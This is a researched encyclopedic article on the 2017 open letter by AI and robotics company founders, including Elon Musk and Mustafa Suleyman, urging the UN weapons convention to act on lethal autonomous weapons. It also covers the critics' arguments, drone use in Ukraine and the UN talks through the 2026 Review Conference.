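# Elon Musk and the 2017 open letter against lethal autonomous weapons

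## How the letter came about and who signed it

In August 2017, 116 founders of robotics and artificial intelligence (AI) companies signed an open letter to the countries that belong to the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. The signers included Elon Musk of Tesla and SpaceX and Mustafa Suleyman of the AI laboratory DeepMind. They warned that lethal autonomous weapons could become a third revolution in warfare, and they asked governments to find a way to protect people from these weapons.

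### The weapons and the treaty

A lethal autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. Campaigners and journalists usually call such weapons killer robots. AI researchers had tried to define the category in the *Autonomous Weapons Open Letter* (2015) of the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that has worked since 2014 to steer powerful technologies away from large-scale harm. The letter's definition covered weapons such as armed quadcopters that search for and kill people who fit a preset description, but not cruise missiles or drones for which a remote pilot makes every targeting decision. Governments had no agreed definition. A year after the 2017 letter, they were still looking for a common characterisation of the systems they were discussing, according to Digital Watch's *CCW Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous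 Weapons Systems* (2018).

The convention, CCW for short, dates from 1980 and aims to ban or restrict weapons that cause combatants unnecessary suffering or strike civilians indiscriminately. Its main text contains only general provisions. The prohibitions are in five annexed protocols, which cover fragments that X-rays cannot detect in the body, mines and booby traps, incendiary weapons, blinding lasers, and explosives left behind by war. A state that joins must accept at least two of the five, according to the Arms Control Association's *Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) At a Glance*. Any member can propose a new protocol to cover new kinds of weapon. In 1995 the members prohibited lasers designed to blind people permanently. UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, cites this as a ban that came before anyone had used the weapon, and campaigners want autonomous weapons banned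 in the same way.

The treaty's members are called High Contracting Parties. There were 123 of them at the end of 2016, and UNODA's *High Contracting Parties and Signatories CCW* now lists 128. They take decisions by consensus, so a single country can block any proposal, as Human Rights Watch's *Countering Consensus Through Humanitarian Disarmament* (2021) complains. Rosert (2021), in *Majorities, Not Consensus*, traces the rule to 1980, when delegates adopted the convention without a vote because they could not agree on how to vote. Later conferences treated that as a precedent. UN lawyers advised in 1995 that the members were free to choose another procedure, but when Rosert wrote they had not done so.

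Many governments wanted to ban anti-personnel landmines, and later cluster munitions, but some CCW members were opposed. Because of the rule, the supporters had to negotiate separate treaties outside the CCW, which they concluded in 1997 and 2008. The blinding-laser protocol is a precedent for a pre-emptive ban, but it is the only one of these three bans that the CCW produced.

CCW members agreed in November 2013 to start discussing autonomous weapons, and they held three informal meetings between 2014 and 2016. They made the talks formal in December 2016 at their Fifth Review Conference, one of the conferences they hold about every five years to review progress and set new tasks. Decision 1 in the United Nations' *Final Document of the Fifth Review Conference* (2016) established a Group of Governmental Experts, open to all members, to meet for ten days in 2017 under Ambassador Amandeep Singh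 Gill of India. The group had to submit a report but did not have to draft a treaty.

The Future of Life Institute's *Killer robots* (2017), the press release for the 2017 letter, states that all 123 members agreed to create the new group, but only 89 of them attended, according to the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Formal talks should lead to killer robots ban* (2016). By then, nineteen states wanted a ban. France, Britain and the United States supported the group but proposed that it concentrate on sharing good practice and making legal reviews of new weapons more transparent. Russia openly opposed creating the group but did not use its power to block it, according to the campaign's *Diplomatic Efforts Falter*.

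### The 2015 letter

By then AI researchers had already made one public appeal. On 28 July 2015, at the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence (IJCAI) in Buenos Aires, Toby Walsh, an AI professor at the University of New South Wales, and the AI researcher Stuart Russell announced an open letter that the Future of Life Institute had helped to organise. More than 1,000 AI and robotics researchers had signed it. The Conversation's *Open letter* also lists the physicist Stephen Hawking, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, the linguist Noam Chomsky and Musk as signatories. Tegmark (2015), in *Open letter on AI weapons*, counted over 1,700 researchers and 11,000 other people at the time of the announcement, and the total on the institute's site has since reached 34,378. Most signatories work outside the field. Of the 20,171 names on a copy that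 the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2015) circulated, 2,981 belonged to AI and robotics researchers.

The researchers warned that autonomous weapons would work and spread, not that they would malfunction. Unlike nuclear arms, these weapons need no costly, hard-to-obtain materials, so every significant military power could mass-produce them once one had begun, and terrorists, dictators and warlords would get them on the black market. The researchers also worried that a public backlash against AI weapons would damage the rest of their field. Their models were chemists and biologists, who had supported treaties against weapons made from their science.

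In the last sentence, they call for "a ban on offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control". Meaningful human control is the standard, favoured by campaigners and many states, that a person must keep real control over each use of force. The word "offensive" excludes defensive systems from the proposed ban.

Walsh later credited this letter with pushing the subject up the UN's agenda and helping to begin formal talks. It may well have helped, but it cannot have started the process, since the CCW had already been holding informal meetings for a year when Walsh and Russell presented it in Buenos Aires.

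### The meeting that did not happen

The Review Conference had scheduled the experts' first session for 24 April 2017 if the funding was in place by 1 March, and for 21 August otherwise. The April session did not go ahead, and on 30 May Ambassador Matthew Rowland of the United Kingdom, who was to chair that year's CCW meetings, announced that the August session was also cancelled. Schmitt (2017) reported in *Money Woes Curtail ‘Killer Robot’ Talks* that a second session was still planned for November, if there were sufficient funds.

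Members pay assessed shares of the cost of CCW meetings, and some had stopped paying. SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, attributes the cancellations to these debts combined with a new UN accounting system that required all the money for a meeting to arrive beforehand. The Review Conference's document gives the deadline as 90 days before a meeting. For a session opening on 21 August, that was 23 May, a week before Rowland's announcement.

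Brazil was the main debtor. Human Rights Watch's *Private Sector Demands Action on Killer Robots* (2017) singled it out from "a handful of countries". The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, which Human Rights Watch co-ordinated, reported that Brazil had last paid its CCW dues in 2010 and owed 86 percent of the arrears across four disarmament treaties, though its share of the CCW's own shortfall may have been different. The sum was small for governments. Walsh put it at "a few hundred thousand dollars" in an interview for IEEE Spectrum's *Industry Urges United Nations to Ban Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, and said people should be angry about it. Because of the arrears, governments held no CCW meeting on these weapons for 19 months, from April 2016 to November 2017. When the members met that November, they adopted new rules on budgets and contributions, which are in the United Nations' *Final report*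 (2017).

### Release in Melbourne

According to Bhandari (2017), the organisers had planned to release the second letter on the first day of the experts' meeting in Geneva. They kept that date even though the meeting did not go ahead. Walsh released the letter at the opening of the 2017 IJCAI conference in Melbourne, with a press conference on the morning of Monday 21 August. In the letter, the signatories expressed regret about the Geneva meeting, which "was due to start today". Online versions are dated 20 August because it was still Sunday in America.

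A press release from the engineering faculty at Walsh's university describes Walsh as a key organiser of the letter. Bhandari called it Walsh's "brainchild", and *Leaders of Top Robotics and AI Companies Call for Ban* (Conn, 2017), the Future of Life Institute's announcement, also credits Walsh with organising it. Ryan Gariepy, co-founder and chief technology officer of the Canadian firm Clearpath Robotics, was the first to sign. The institute published the text and the names as *An Open Letter to the United Nations Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons* (2017), which gave Walsh's university email as the address for companies that wanted to join.

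Some newspapers gave Musk a leading role. The Guardian, in a headline preserved in James Madison University's *Elon Musk leads 116 experts calling for outright ban of killer robots* (2017), described him as leading the group, and the NZ Herald reported that he and Walsh co-ordinated the release. Neither the press release nor the institute's announcement supports these accounts. Both list Musk first among the notable signatories, which may explain the newspapers' versions, but the press release quotes Walsh, Gariepy, Russell and the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, and has no statement from Musk. The full list of signatories is ordered by country and then by surname, and Musk appears near the end, between the founders of Deepen AI and Carbon Robotics.

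Editors had an obvious reason to feature Musk's name, since he had repeatedly warned about AI in general and the weapons letter looked like another such warning. In 2014 he had called AI humanity's "biggest existential threat" (Live Science, 2017). In July 2017 he told a meeting of US governors that it was "a fundamental existential risk for human civilization" (WNCW, *Elon Musk Warns Governors*, 2017). On 11 August, nine days before the letter, while North Korea was threatening a missile strike near Guam, he tweeted that AI posed "vastly more risk than North Korea" (Segarra, *Elon Musk*, 2017).

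Musk also had a tie to the letter's publisher, the Future of Life Institute. *Elon Musk donates $10M to our research program* (Galef, 2015) announced his gift to the institute in January 2015, two and a half years before the letter. The money went to research on keeping AI beneficial, and weapons were a minor part of that research. Of the 37 projects in the Oxford Martin School's *Musk aims to save world from evil AI*, one received $136,000 to study AI weapons and how to keep them under meaningful human control.

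### The signatories

Several of the best-known AI researchers signed as company founders. Demis Hassabis and Suleyman share a line for DeepMind, which Google owned. Geoffrey Hinton signed as founder of DNNResearch, Bengio as founder of Element AI, Russell as founder of Bayesian Logic, and Jürgen Schmidhuber with four colleagues from the Swiss firm Nnaisense. The robot makers who signed include Jerome Monceaux, a founder of the French company behind the Nao and Pepper robots, and James Chow of UBTECH in China. About 30 of the 110 lines are from the United States, and two each are from China and Russia. Nobody signed for the big arms manufacturers. *Elon Musk and AI Experts Call for Total Ban on Robotic Weapons* (Morris, 2017) lists four of them, Raytheon, Dassault, MiG and BAE Systems, as having autonomous weapons or their precursors on sale or in development.

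Sources give different totals for the signatories. The press release reports 116 founders from 26 countries, Conn wrote of "nearly 100 companies", and the counter beside the letter shows 110 signatures. The 110 is the number of lines in the list, and one line can name several founders of the same company. The list names 137 people, counting only once a founder who appears under two spellings. This is more than 116 almost certainly because companies kept joining after the release. The list includes firms from Latvia and New Zealand, neither of which is among the 26 countries in the press release. IEEE Spectrum's subheading wrongly gives 116 as the number of companies represented, when it is the number of founders.

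The press release presents the letter as the first joint stance by AI and robotics companies on autonomous weapons. Walsh told IEEE Spectrum that half the reason for a second letter was to show that the industry putting AI into people's lives shared the concern of the research community, which had produced the first. The other half was to add impetus to the stalled talks. Musk and Hassabis had also signed the 2015 letter, which Russell had helped to launch. This time they spoke for companies, and the letter opens with the words "As companies building the technologies".

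That claim is a little overstated. A founder's signature does not bind a company, still less its parent company, and according to the list, Uber had acquired one of the firms and Thales, a French defence group, another. The signatories also promised nothing about their own products; a pledge of that kind came only in 2018. According to the press release, only one company, Gariepy's Clearpath, had formally called for a ban on lethal autonomous weapons before the letter.

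## What the letter warned of, what it asked for, and how critics answered

The letter has three short paragraphs. In the second, the signatories urge the governments in the Group of Governmental Experts to "work hard at finding means" to prevent an arms race in autonomous weapons, protect civilians from their misuse and avoid their destabilising effects. They ask them to double their efforts at the November meeting and offer the experts technical advice from their own researchers and engineers. The third paragraph contains the warnings and ends with a plea to "find a way to protect us all from these dangers".

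In the text that the Future of Life Institute published, the signatories do not ask for a ban or mention a treaty or regulation. A government could have responded with export controls, testing standards or a code of conduct and still claimed to be doing what they asked.

### The dispute over a ban

Most newspaper readers learned instead that the letter called for a ban. According to the first sentence of the press release on the Future of Life Institute's site, the founders were urging the UN to "ban their use internationally", and Conn also described the letter as a call for a ban. Morris's article for Fortune had a headline about a "total ban", although Morris noticed that the letter was "more circumspect" and that the ban came from the press release.

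In Wired on 22 August, Simonite (2017) called the headlines in The Guardian and The Washington Post misleading in *Sorry, Banning 'Killer Robots' Just Isn't Practical*. Some campaigners had read the letter more carefully than the press. In *We do not have long to act*, Article 36, a British group that wants a prohibition, reported only that the founders had called on the CCW to redouble its effort.

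Rebecca Crootof, a Yale legal scholar who preferred regulation to a ban, thought the letter's vagueness was "clearly intentional". Her remark appears in The Cipher Brief's *Killer Robots Drive Concern but Odds of Ban Less Clear* (2017). The commentary is probably by Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, who made many of the same points in a signed essay a month later. It notes that many of the signatories had also signed an explicit call for a ban on offensive weapons in 2015, and infers from the milder wording of 2017 that they agreed on the danger but not on the remedy.

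Some evidence supports that inference. Amir Husain, founder of the AI company SparkCognition, told a reporter that a blanket ban would be "unworkable and unenforceable", and The National Interest's *'Terminator' Robots* (2017) identifies Husain as a signatory. However, the institute's list includes neither him nor his company. The wording also has a simpler possible explanation. The experts' group had no mandate to negotiate a treaty, so the organisers may have asked it only for what it could deliver.

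The organisers themselves wanted a ban. Walsh told IEEE Spectrum that an international ban, like those on chemical weapons and blinding lasers, was probably the best way to limit these weapons. Gariepy and Russell said much the same in the press release. A spokesperson for Walsh's university argued that listing the weapons under the CCW would "effectively" ban them. CCW members did ban blinding lasers, but they only restricted landmines, and they could likewise restrict autonomous weapons without banning them.

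### Revolution and scale

The signatories gave almost no argument for their warnings. In five sentences, they claimed that autonomous weapons could be a third revolution in warfare, that conflicts would become larger and faster, that despots, terrorists and hackers could turn the weapons on innocent people, and that governments had little time before the change became hard to reverse. Most of the reasoning is in the 2015 letter or the organisers' other statements.

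The 2015 letter names gunpowder and nuclear arms as the first two revolutions in warfare. Two American law professors, Jeremy Rabkin and John Yoo, rejected the nuclear comparison in a September 2017 Wall Street Journal essay, *‘Killer Robots’ Can Make War Less Awful*. They argued that robots will have the opposite effect to nuclear weapons, because robots will make war more precise and less destructive. The Pentagon has also argued that autonomy can spare civilians.

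As evidence, *Killer Robots Will Save Human Lives* (Rabkin and Yoo, 2017) cites estimates that American drone strikes in Pakistan killed 158 civilians between 2006 and 2015, compared with 2,789 members of al-Qaeda, the Taliban or allied groups. But people flew those drones by remote control and chose the targets. Even if the estimates are right, they are evidence for precise weapons, not autonomous ones.

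The essay's argument for autonomy itself is that human soldiers get tired and emotional, and so make errors of judgement and use too much force. Scharre, in the World Economic Forum's *The trouble with trying to ban 'killer robots'* (2017), accepted that machines might one day make better targeting decisions. A machine could perhaps learn to tell whether a person is holding a rifle or a rake. But commanders also have to judge whether an attack's civilian deaths would be out of proportion to its military value, and Scharre thought this would be very difficult for AI because the judgement depends on the wider context.

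Russell answered Rabkin and Yoo that remote-controlled drones need people to fly them, and that without this limit a handful of people could launch tens of millions of weapons and potentially wipe out an entire ethnic group. East Bay Express' *UC Berkeley Professor Calls for Speeding Up the Drone Arms Race* quotes the email in which he made this argument. Making weapons more precise would not remove the danger, since a massacre of one ethnic group would require weapons that can tell people apart. Still, tens of millions of drones need factories and transport, which a handful of people do not usually have, so the danger at that scale would come first from states.

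The two sides also disagreed about whether robots make war more likely. The 2015 signatories granted that replacing soldiers with machines reduces casualties for the owner, but feared it would also lower the threshold for going to war. Rabkin and Yoo replied that leaders matter more than technology, since George W. Bush and Barack Obama had roughly the same military and used it very differently. Yet in the same essay they recommend robotic weapons because these reduce the costs that discourage the United States from intervening abroad, so they welcome the lower threshold that the signatories feared.

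### Speed and temptation

The signatories warned of conflict "at timescales faster than humans can comprehend". Armed forces had already handed some decisions to machines for the sake of speed. No crew can react in time to an anti-tank rocket, so some vehicles protect their crews with systems that automatically detect and destroy incoming rockets. Scharre, in a World Economic Forum essay, counts more than 30 countries with autonomous defensive weapons that people supervise and can stop.

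Speed becomes more dangerous when both sides depend on it. In May 2016, Robert Work, then the US deputy defence secretary, asked how the United States should respond if its rivals adopted "Terminators" that made decisions faster, "even if they're bad" (quoted in Scharre 2018, *Autonomous Weapons and the Future of War*). Gregory Allen, like Scharre a CNAS analyst, thought that armed forces would find such weapons too tempting for a full ban to succeed.

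Allen's point is a good objection to a ban, but it also supports the letter's warning. If each side adopts faster machines because it expects the other to do so, they produce the arms race that the signatories wanted to prevent. Wendy Anderson, general manager of SparkCognition's defence business, reasoned this way when she told The National Interest that other countries would keep pursuing the technology and "we cannot afford to fall behind".

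### Terrorists, despots and hackers

In 2015 the researchers had predicted that terrorists would get autonomous weapons on the black market. The Cipher Brief's commentator replied that a ban would not stop people willing to violate it. Saddam Hussein and Bashar al-Assad both used chemical weapons despite the widespread horror at them. Worse, the commentator argued, a ban might prevent law-abiding countries from using automation to defend themselves.

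Supporters of a ban can answer that fewer weapons would reach the black market if the major powers did not mass-produce them. That argument is weaker if terrorists can build their own. Andy Ilachinski, a scientist at the Center for Naval Analyses, said in 2017 that anyone could buy a couple of drones for less than a thousand dollars, download AI code and install it. Ilachinski shared Musk's unease about AI but thought it was too late to contain the technology.

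The letter mentioned hacking only briefly. Scharre described the worst case, in which an enemy hacks or deceives a whole fleet into attacking the wrong targets, perhaps including its owner's troops. With nobody supervising, the weapons might keep attacking until they ran out of ammunition. Rabkin and Yoo expected the usual safeguards to cope with malfunctions, because manufacturers are liable for faulty products and disasters lead to investigation and reform. Liability may make a manufacturer more careful, but it will not deter an enemy who has taken over the weapons.

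The founders left out two of the campaigners' main arguments. Human Rights Watch (2016) had argued that fully autonomous weapons would have difficulty complying with the laws of war and would leave a gap in accountability when they killed unlawfully. Walsh shared the legal worry, telling IEEE Spectrum that in the short term "stupid AI" was more troubling than smart AI. Rabkin and Yoo denied that there would be a gap, since people would still give the weapons their targets, missions and operating procedures. Gariepy was less sure, since it was an open question whether a person who activated such a weapon was authorising a single shot or attacks over a set period.

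### Whether a ban could work

Few of the critics disputed that the technology was close. In August 2016 General Paul Selva, vice chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, said of robots that could decide whether to harm an adversary, "It's not terribly good. But it's here." Scharre told diplomats in November 2017 that autonomous weapons were already possible for simple missions, though no country had said it would build them (*Remarks by Paul Scharre to the United Nations Group of Governmental Experts*, 2017).

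The comparison with Pandora's box is more doubtful. The signatories wrote that the box would be "hard to close", but armies had used landmines and poison gas for years before most governments agreed to give them up. The Cipher Brief's commentary counts the bans on both as largely successful. It lists a pope's twelfth-century ban on crossbows and the early twentieth-century attempts to regulate submarines and aircraft as failures. The commentator thought that restraint depends on a clear understanding of which weapons are forbidden, and autonomous weapons had no agreed definition.

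When IEEE Spectrum asked whether a purely technological ban was realistic, Gariepy, the letter's first signatory, could not identify any feature that both makes a weapon fully autonomous and is easy for an outsider to audit. The same drone might or might not need a person's approval before each attack, depending on its software. Rabkin and Yoo likewise thought a ban on military development would be almost impossible to verify, because the technology that drives a car can also drive a tank.

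Gariepy still supported a ban, saying in the press release that the development of these weapons "should be banned on an international scale". But the practical measure Gariepy proposed to IEEE Spectrum was a fail-safe on both autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons that would let investigators trace who had authorised an attack. Gariepy also hoped that governments would come to see autonomous killing as unacceptable, which could restrain them even without a specific ban.

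Human Rights Watch answered the doubters within days of the letter, arguing that none of them was making a serious case for the unchecked development of weapons without meaningful human control. That was fair to Scharre and Crootof, who wanted some limits, but not true of Rabkin and Yoo, who published soon afterwards and opposed restraining the technology on the grounds that the United States would lose an advantage. Human Rights Watch wanted countries to pass their own bans and to start negotiating a treaty in 2018, outside the CCW if necessary, but it did not explain how inspectors would verify a ban.

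### Aegis and the Harpy

The 2017 letter does not define a lethal autonomous weapon. Since 2012, the Pentagon had used much the same definition as the campaigners, and at least two weapons already in service fit it.

Aegis is the US Navy's system of radars, computers and missiles for defending ships. Its crew can make each decision to fire or switch to an automatic mode, in which the system selects and shoots at incoming threats. In that mode it meets the Pentagon's definition of an autonomous weapon, according to Quillette's *In Defence of Combat Robots* (2018), and countries that own it consider a ban premature. In the Arms Control Association's *Stopping ‘Killer Robots’*, the political scientist Frank Sauer suggested that governments could exempt systems that protect human life by firing only at incoming munitions. Aegis does not quite qualify, because it can also shoot down aircraft.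 In 1988 the crew of an Aegis cruiser, the USS Vincennes, mistook an Iranian airliner for a fighter and killed 290 people, though in that case people decided to fire.

The Harpy is an Israeli drone with a built-in warhead. After launch, it circles over an area until it detects signals from an enemy radar, then dives into the radar and explodes. Its operators choose the area and the type of target, but they do not approve the particular radar it hits. Israel has sold it abroad since the 1990s, including to China.

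The letter's warnings apply only partly to Aegis and the Harpy. Speed is the whole purpose of Aegis's automatic mode, and an enemy could try to deceive or hack it, but no terrorist group could run a warship's defences. The 2015 signatories would have excluded Aegis from their proposed ban because it is defensive. The Harpy is an offensive weapon that finds its own targets, and its export shows that such weapons spread. But it attacks only radars, so it would be of little use to a despot who wanted to terrorise a population. The founders' worst fears concern cheap weapons that recognise and hunt people, like the quadcopters in the 2015 letter. But they did not limit their warning to such weapons, so it also covers Aegis and the Harpy.

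### Drones in Ukraine

The war in Ukraine has provided the best evidence on the letter's predictions. Most of the AI in use there helps a human operator. In August 2026 ForUA's *ШІ почав контролювати безпілотники на полі бою*, citing Ukraine's defence ministry, reported that more than 200 Ukrainian companies were developing or making drones that use AI. Soldiers could choose from 46 such products on a state marketplace, including modules that recognise targets or automatically steer a drone to its target. The ministry wants every drone at the front to have machine vision and AI.

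These modules are useful because jamming often cuts the link between pilot and drone. If the pilot chooses a vehicle and the software only follows it for the last stretch, a person has still selected the target. УНН's *Без GPS і постійного зв’язку* (2026) concluded that AI could not yet fully replace the operator. But the division between the pilot's role and the software's is becoming less clear. In Мартищенко's *«Знайшов – уразив. Уже без оператора»*, a soldier told Ukraine's Radio Svoboda that the AI can spot and mark a target a kilometre away that the pilot may not see. A pilot who approves a target on that basis is relying heavily on the software's identification of it.

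Evidence of weapons that choose their own targets is much scarcer. In June 2025 Ukraine's military intelligence reported that a Russian drone, the V2U, could search for and select targets with AI, but this does not prove that it had done so. The best-documented case is from 6 July 2026, when a Russian Molniya drone exploded near a petrol station in the city of Zaporizhzhia and killed three people. They were the first civilian deaths that Ukraine had documented from a drone with an experimental autonomous targeting system, according to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026).

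The drone had no link to an operator. Staples (2026), in *The AI drone that killed on its own*, reports that investigators found no antenna in the wreckage, only a small Nvidia computer of the kind hobbyists buy for a few hundred dollars. The software had learned to recognise propane tanks and steered the drone towards some at the station. The drone missed them and hit a wall, and the explosion killed three people sheltering nearby.

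Hindustan Times' *A drone picked its own target, and killed three in Ukraine* (2026) and Meduza's *NYT* (2026) are only partly right to describe the drone as acting alone (Meduza calls it "fully autonomous"). Its operators had sent it towards a particular site, where the AI chose what to hit. It therefore had more independence than a cruise missile whose exact target people have picked, but much less than a weapon that searches a city for people to attack. Both accounts come from one New York Times investigation, which relied on Ukrainian officers and on specialists who had examined the wreckage.

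The founders' prediction that autonomous weapons would spread has held up best. Nvidia does not sell the computer in Russia, but *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (Ruberry, 2026) reported that buyers can get it through resale markets. The 2015 signatories had expected autonomous weapons to need no costly or rare materials, and this one did not. However, the user was a major military power, not a terrorist group. The same facts also support the critics, since a treaty could hardly forbid a computer that hobbyists use.

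The war has not yet borne out the warnings about scale and speed. Both armies use enormous numbers of drones, but people still direct most of them, and one drone hitting a petrol station does not show that the fighting has become too fast for humans to follow. Scale could change first. If Ukraine's ministry meets its goal, every drone at the front will have the hardware for automatic homing, and removing the pilot's choice of target might then take little more than new software. The Zaporizhzhia attack counts against the claim that autonomy spares civilians, but human pilots also miss, and a single case cannot show whether they miss more or less often than autonomous drones.

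## What the UN weapons talks have done since the letter

The Group of Governmental Experts finally met in Geneva from 13 to 17 November 2017. The founders had asked governments to double their efforts at this session. The group met for five days that year, half the time the Review Conference had planned. Delegates agreed that international humanitarian law, the rules on conduct in war, applies fully to autonomous weapons, that states remain responsible for the weapons they deploy, and that the CCW was the right place to discuss the subject. They recommended ten more days of talks in 2018. They did not agree on a definition of autonomous weapons, and they had no mandate to negotiate a treaty.

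### The guiding principles

In August 2018 the experts agreed on ten "possible guiding principles". A year later they added an eleventh, on how people and machines should interact, and CCW members endorsed the full set in November 2019. Several principles restate existing law. People remain responsible for decisions to use weapons, because accountability cannot pass to a machine, and a state that develops a new weapon must check whether international law prohibits it. Under another principle, which covers two of the founders' fears, states should consider both safeguards against hacking and the risk that terrorists will acquire the weapons.

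The eleven principles are a non-binding political statement in a meeting report, so a government that endorsed them and then ignored the one on hacking would not be breaking a treaty. Only a protocol could bind states, and only those that joined it. Even the blinding-laser protocol had 111 parties in May 2026, out of 128 CCW members, according to the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026).

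Many members hoped to move on to a treaty at the Sixth Review Conference in December 2021. Russia, India and the United States opposed this, and the United States had suggested a non-binding code of conduct earlier that month. The conference gave the experts ten days in 2022 to consider proposals and "elaborate" possible measures. In a May 2023 report, the experts agreed that states must not use autonomous weapons that cannot comply with humanitarian law, and that they should limit the targets, duration, area and scale of operations with other autonomous weapons. This agreement was more specific than the principles, but it was not part of a treaty.

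### Votes in New York

Supporters of a treaty also took the subject to the UN General Assembly, which can pass resolutions by majority vote. In December 2023, 152 states voted for its first resolution on autonomous weapons. In December 2024, 166 states supported a second, which set up consultations in New York in May 2025 that were open to countries outside the CCW. In November 2025, 156 states backed a third in the First Committee, the Assembly's disarmament committee.

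The committee voted again on 29 October 2026, less than three weeks before the next Review Conference. The vote was 163 in favour and five against, with nine abstentions (Løvold, 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*). The United States, which had voted for the 2023 resolution, voted against this one, as did Russia, Belarus, North Korea and Israel. China abstained.

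These majorities are a little less impressive than they look. The 2026 resolution calls on CCW members to negotiate "an instrument", which could mean voluntary guidelines or a treaty, so a state could vote for the resolution without wanting binding rules. The General Assembly also cannot instruct the CCW.

In July 2023, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on states to conclude a treaty by 2026 that would prohibit autonomous weapons that work without human control and cannot comply with humanitarian law, and regulate all other autonomous weapons. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) describes 2026 as his deadline for launching negotiations, which would have been easier to meet, but governments missed both deadlines.

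### The rolling text

Guterres was proposing a two-tier approach, which forbids some autonomous weapons and regulates the rest. Most of the disagreement is about which weapons to forbid. A ban that covers only weapons nobody could use lawfully adds little, because using them is already illegal. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) wants to ban all autonomous weapons that target people and all those whose behaviour their users cannot predict. That would change the law, and it would cover the weapons that the founders feared most.

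In November 2023 CCW members asked their group of experts to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). This wording left open whether the instrument would be legally binding, so governments that wanted a treaty and governments that wanted guidelines could work on the same text. The group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, introduced a draft in 2024 and kept revising it, which is why diplomats call it the rolling text.

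The December 2025 version, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), opens with the caution that "nothing has reached consensus until everything has reached consensus", so any delegation could reopen any paragraph up to the last day. Supporters tried to settle the draft before that could happen. In September 2025 Brazil told the group, on behalf of 42 countries, that the text was already a sufficient basis for negotiations. By August 2026 more than 70 states agreed, 66 of them CCW members, according to the Stop Killer Robots campaign's briefing *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026). The annual meeting of CCW members in November 2025 did little to help. It lasted 31 minutes and delegates skipped the general debate, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 5*.

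The experts held their last session from 31 August to 4 September 2026. *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome* (Le Poidevin, 2026) reports that on the final day, diplomats doubted there would be any agreement because of opposition from the United States and Russia. The group did adopt a report by consensus. A week later, Austria's delegate complained that a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs had been removed, according to an automatic transcript of a preparatory meeting (United Nations, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*).

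### What the experts agreed

The report describes a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and other technology that can identify, select and attack a target without an operator intervening. The definition excludes cases where the person planning or carrying out the attack chooses the specific target and when to strike.

Under that exclusion, a Ukrainian drone that follows a vehicle its pilot has picked would probably fall outside the description. The Harpy would fall within it because its operators do not choose the particular radar it attacks. The Russian drone in Zaporizhzhia would too, if investigators are right that its software chose the propane tanks. After twelve years of talks, governments had a shared description of the weapons they were discussing, though only for the purposes of the CCW.

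The other elements concern how armed forces use such weapons. According to 日本時事新聞, states should:

- keep the weapons under responsible human command and control;
- limit the scale, duration and area of an operation and the types of target;
- make it possible, where feasible, to stop or disable a weapon;
- guard against bias in data and AI models, and against operators' tendency to trust a machine too readily.

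The report also repeats that responsibility cannot pass to a machine. Much of this already appeared in the 2019 principles and the 2023 conclusions. The new report mainly adds detail about AI and brings the measures together in one agreed text.

In den Bosch called the text "a monumental result", but the ICRC pointed out that the experts had failed to agree on the content of any new prohibitions or restrictions and had mostly confirmed general principles of humanitarian law. A ban on unpredictable weapons had broad support but did not make it into the final version, so the first of the two tiers lost most of its value.

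The experts asked the Review Conference to endorse the elements and to decide, by consensus, what the group should do next. At the preparatory meeting, Russia's delegate said there were no convincing arguments for new restrictions and that these weapons could make war less harmful to civilians. The delegate wanted the group to remain a forum for discussion, while Austria wanted it to have a mandate to negotiate.

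### The Seventh Review Conference

Governments arrived in Geneva on 16 November 2026 with three rival plans. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted the experts to negotiate a new protocol within a year. Their proposal contained no specific prohibitions but required the negotiators to build on the September elements (Løvold, 2026, *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks*). Ambassador Elmer Schialer of Peru, who was to chair the relevant committee, offered a compromise that allowed two years to negotiate a protocol.

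The United States proposed five years of work on a non-binding document. It argued that governments could revise such a document as technology changed and apply it without waiting for ratification. It also said nobody had shown a need for new legal limits.

| Plan | Result | Deadline | Meeting days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven states | New protocol | Draft in 2027 | 25 in 2027 |
| Schialer | New protocol | Draft in 2028 | 15 a year |
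| United States | Non-binding document | First version by the end of 2029 | 10 a year |
| Adopted mandate | Instrument of undecided legal force | Report in 2028 | 10 a year |

Russia stopped the conference before delegates could discuss any of them. Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026) reports that Russia blocked the agenda on the first morning in a dispute over the rights of observers such as the European Union. One objection was enough because procedural decisions also require consensus. Members never adopted an agenda or rules of procedure. They spent the week in informal talks, and Russia kept the observers out of those too.

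Most of the countries at the talks wanted binding rules. Stop Killer Robots counted 98 of them at the midpoint, in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. Russia and the United States resisted, and according to Stanciuc (2026), in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*, two EU diplomats told Politico that Britain, South Korea, Japan, Turkey and Israel did too. The diplomats were anonymous, but their claim about Japan fits a 2024 submission to the UN, in which the Japanese government asked for "effective rules" rather than legally binding ones. France wanted a document with both binding and non-binding parts, and Germany wanted an "international instrument".

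*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) is the fullest account of the last night. Løvold writes for a newsletter of Lex International, a group that wants a treaty, and relies partly on unnamed delegates. By Thursday evening, according to Løvold, delegations had put every operative part of Schialer's plan in square brackets, which mark disputed wording. On Friday a "framework protocol" appeared, which nobody seemed able to explain. The proposal then became a protocol, then an instrument with a presumption that it would be a protocol, then an instrument with binding and non-binding elements.

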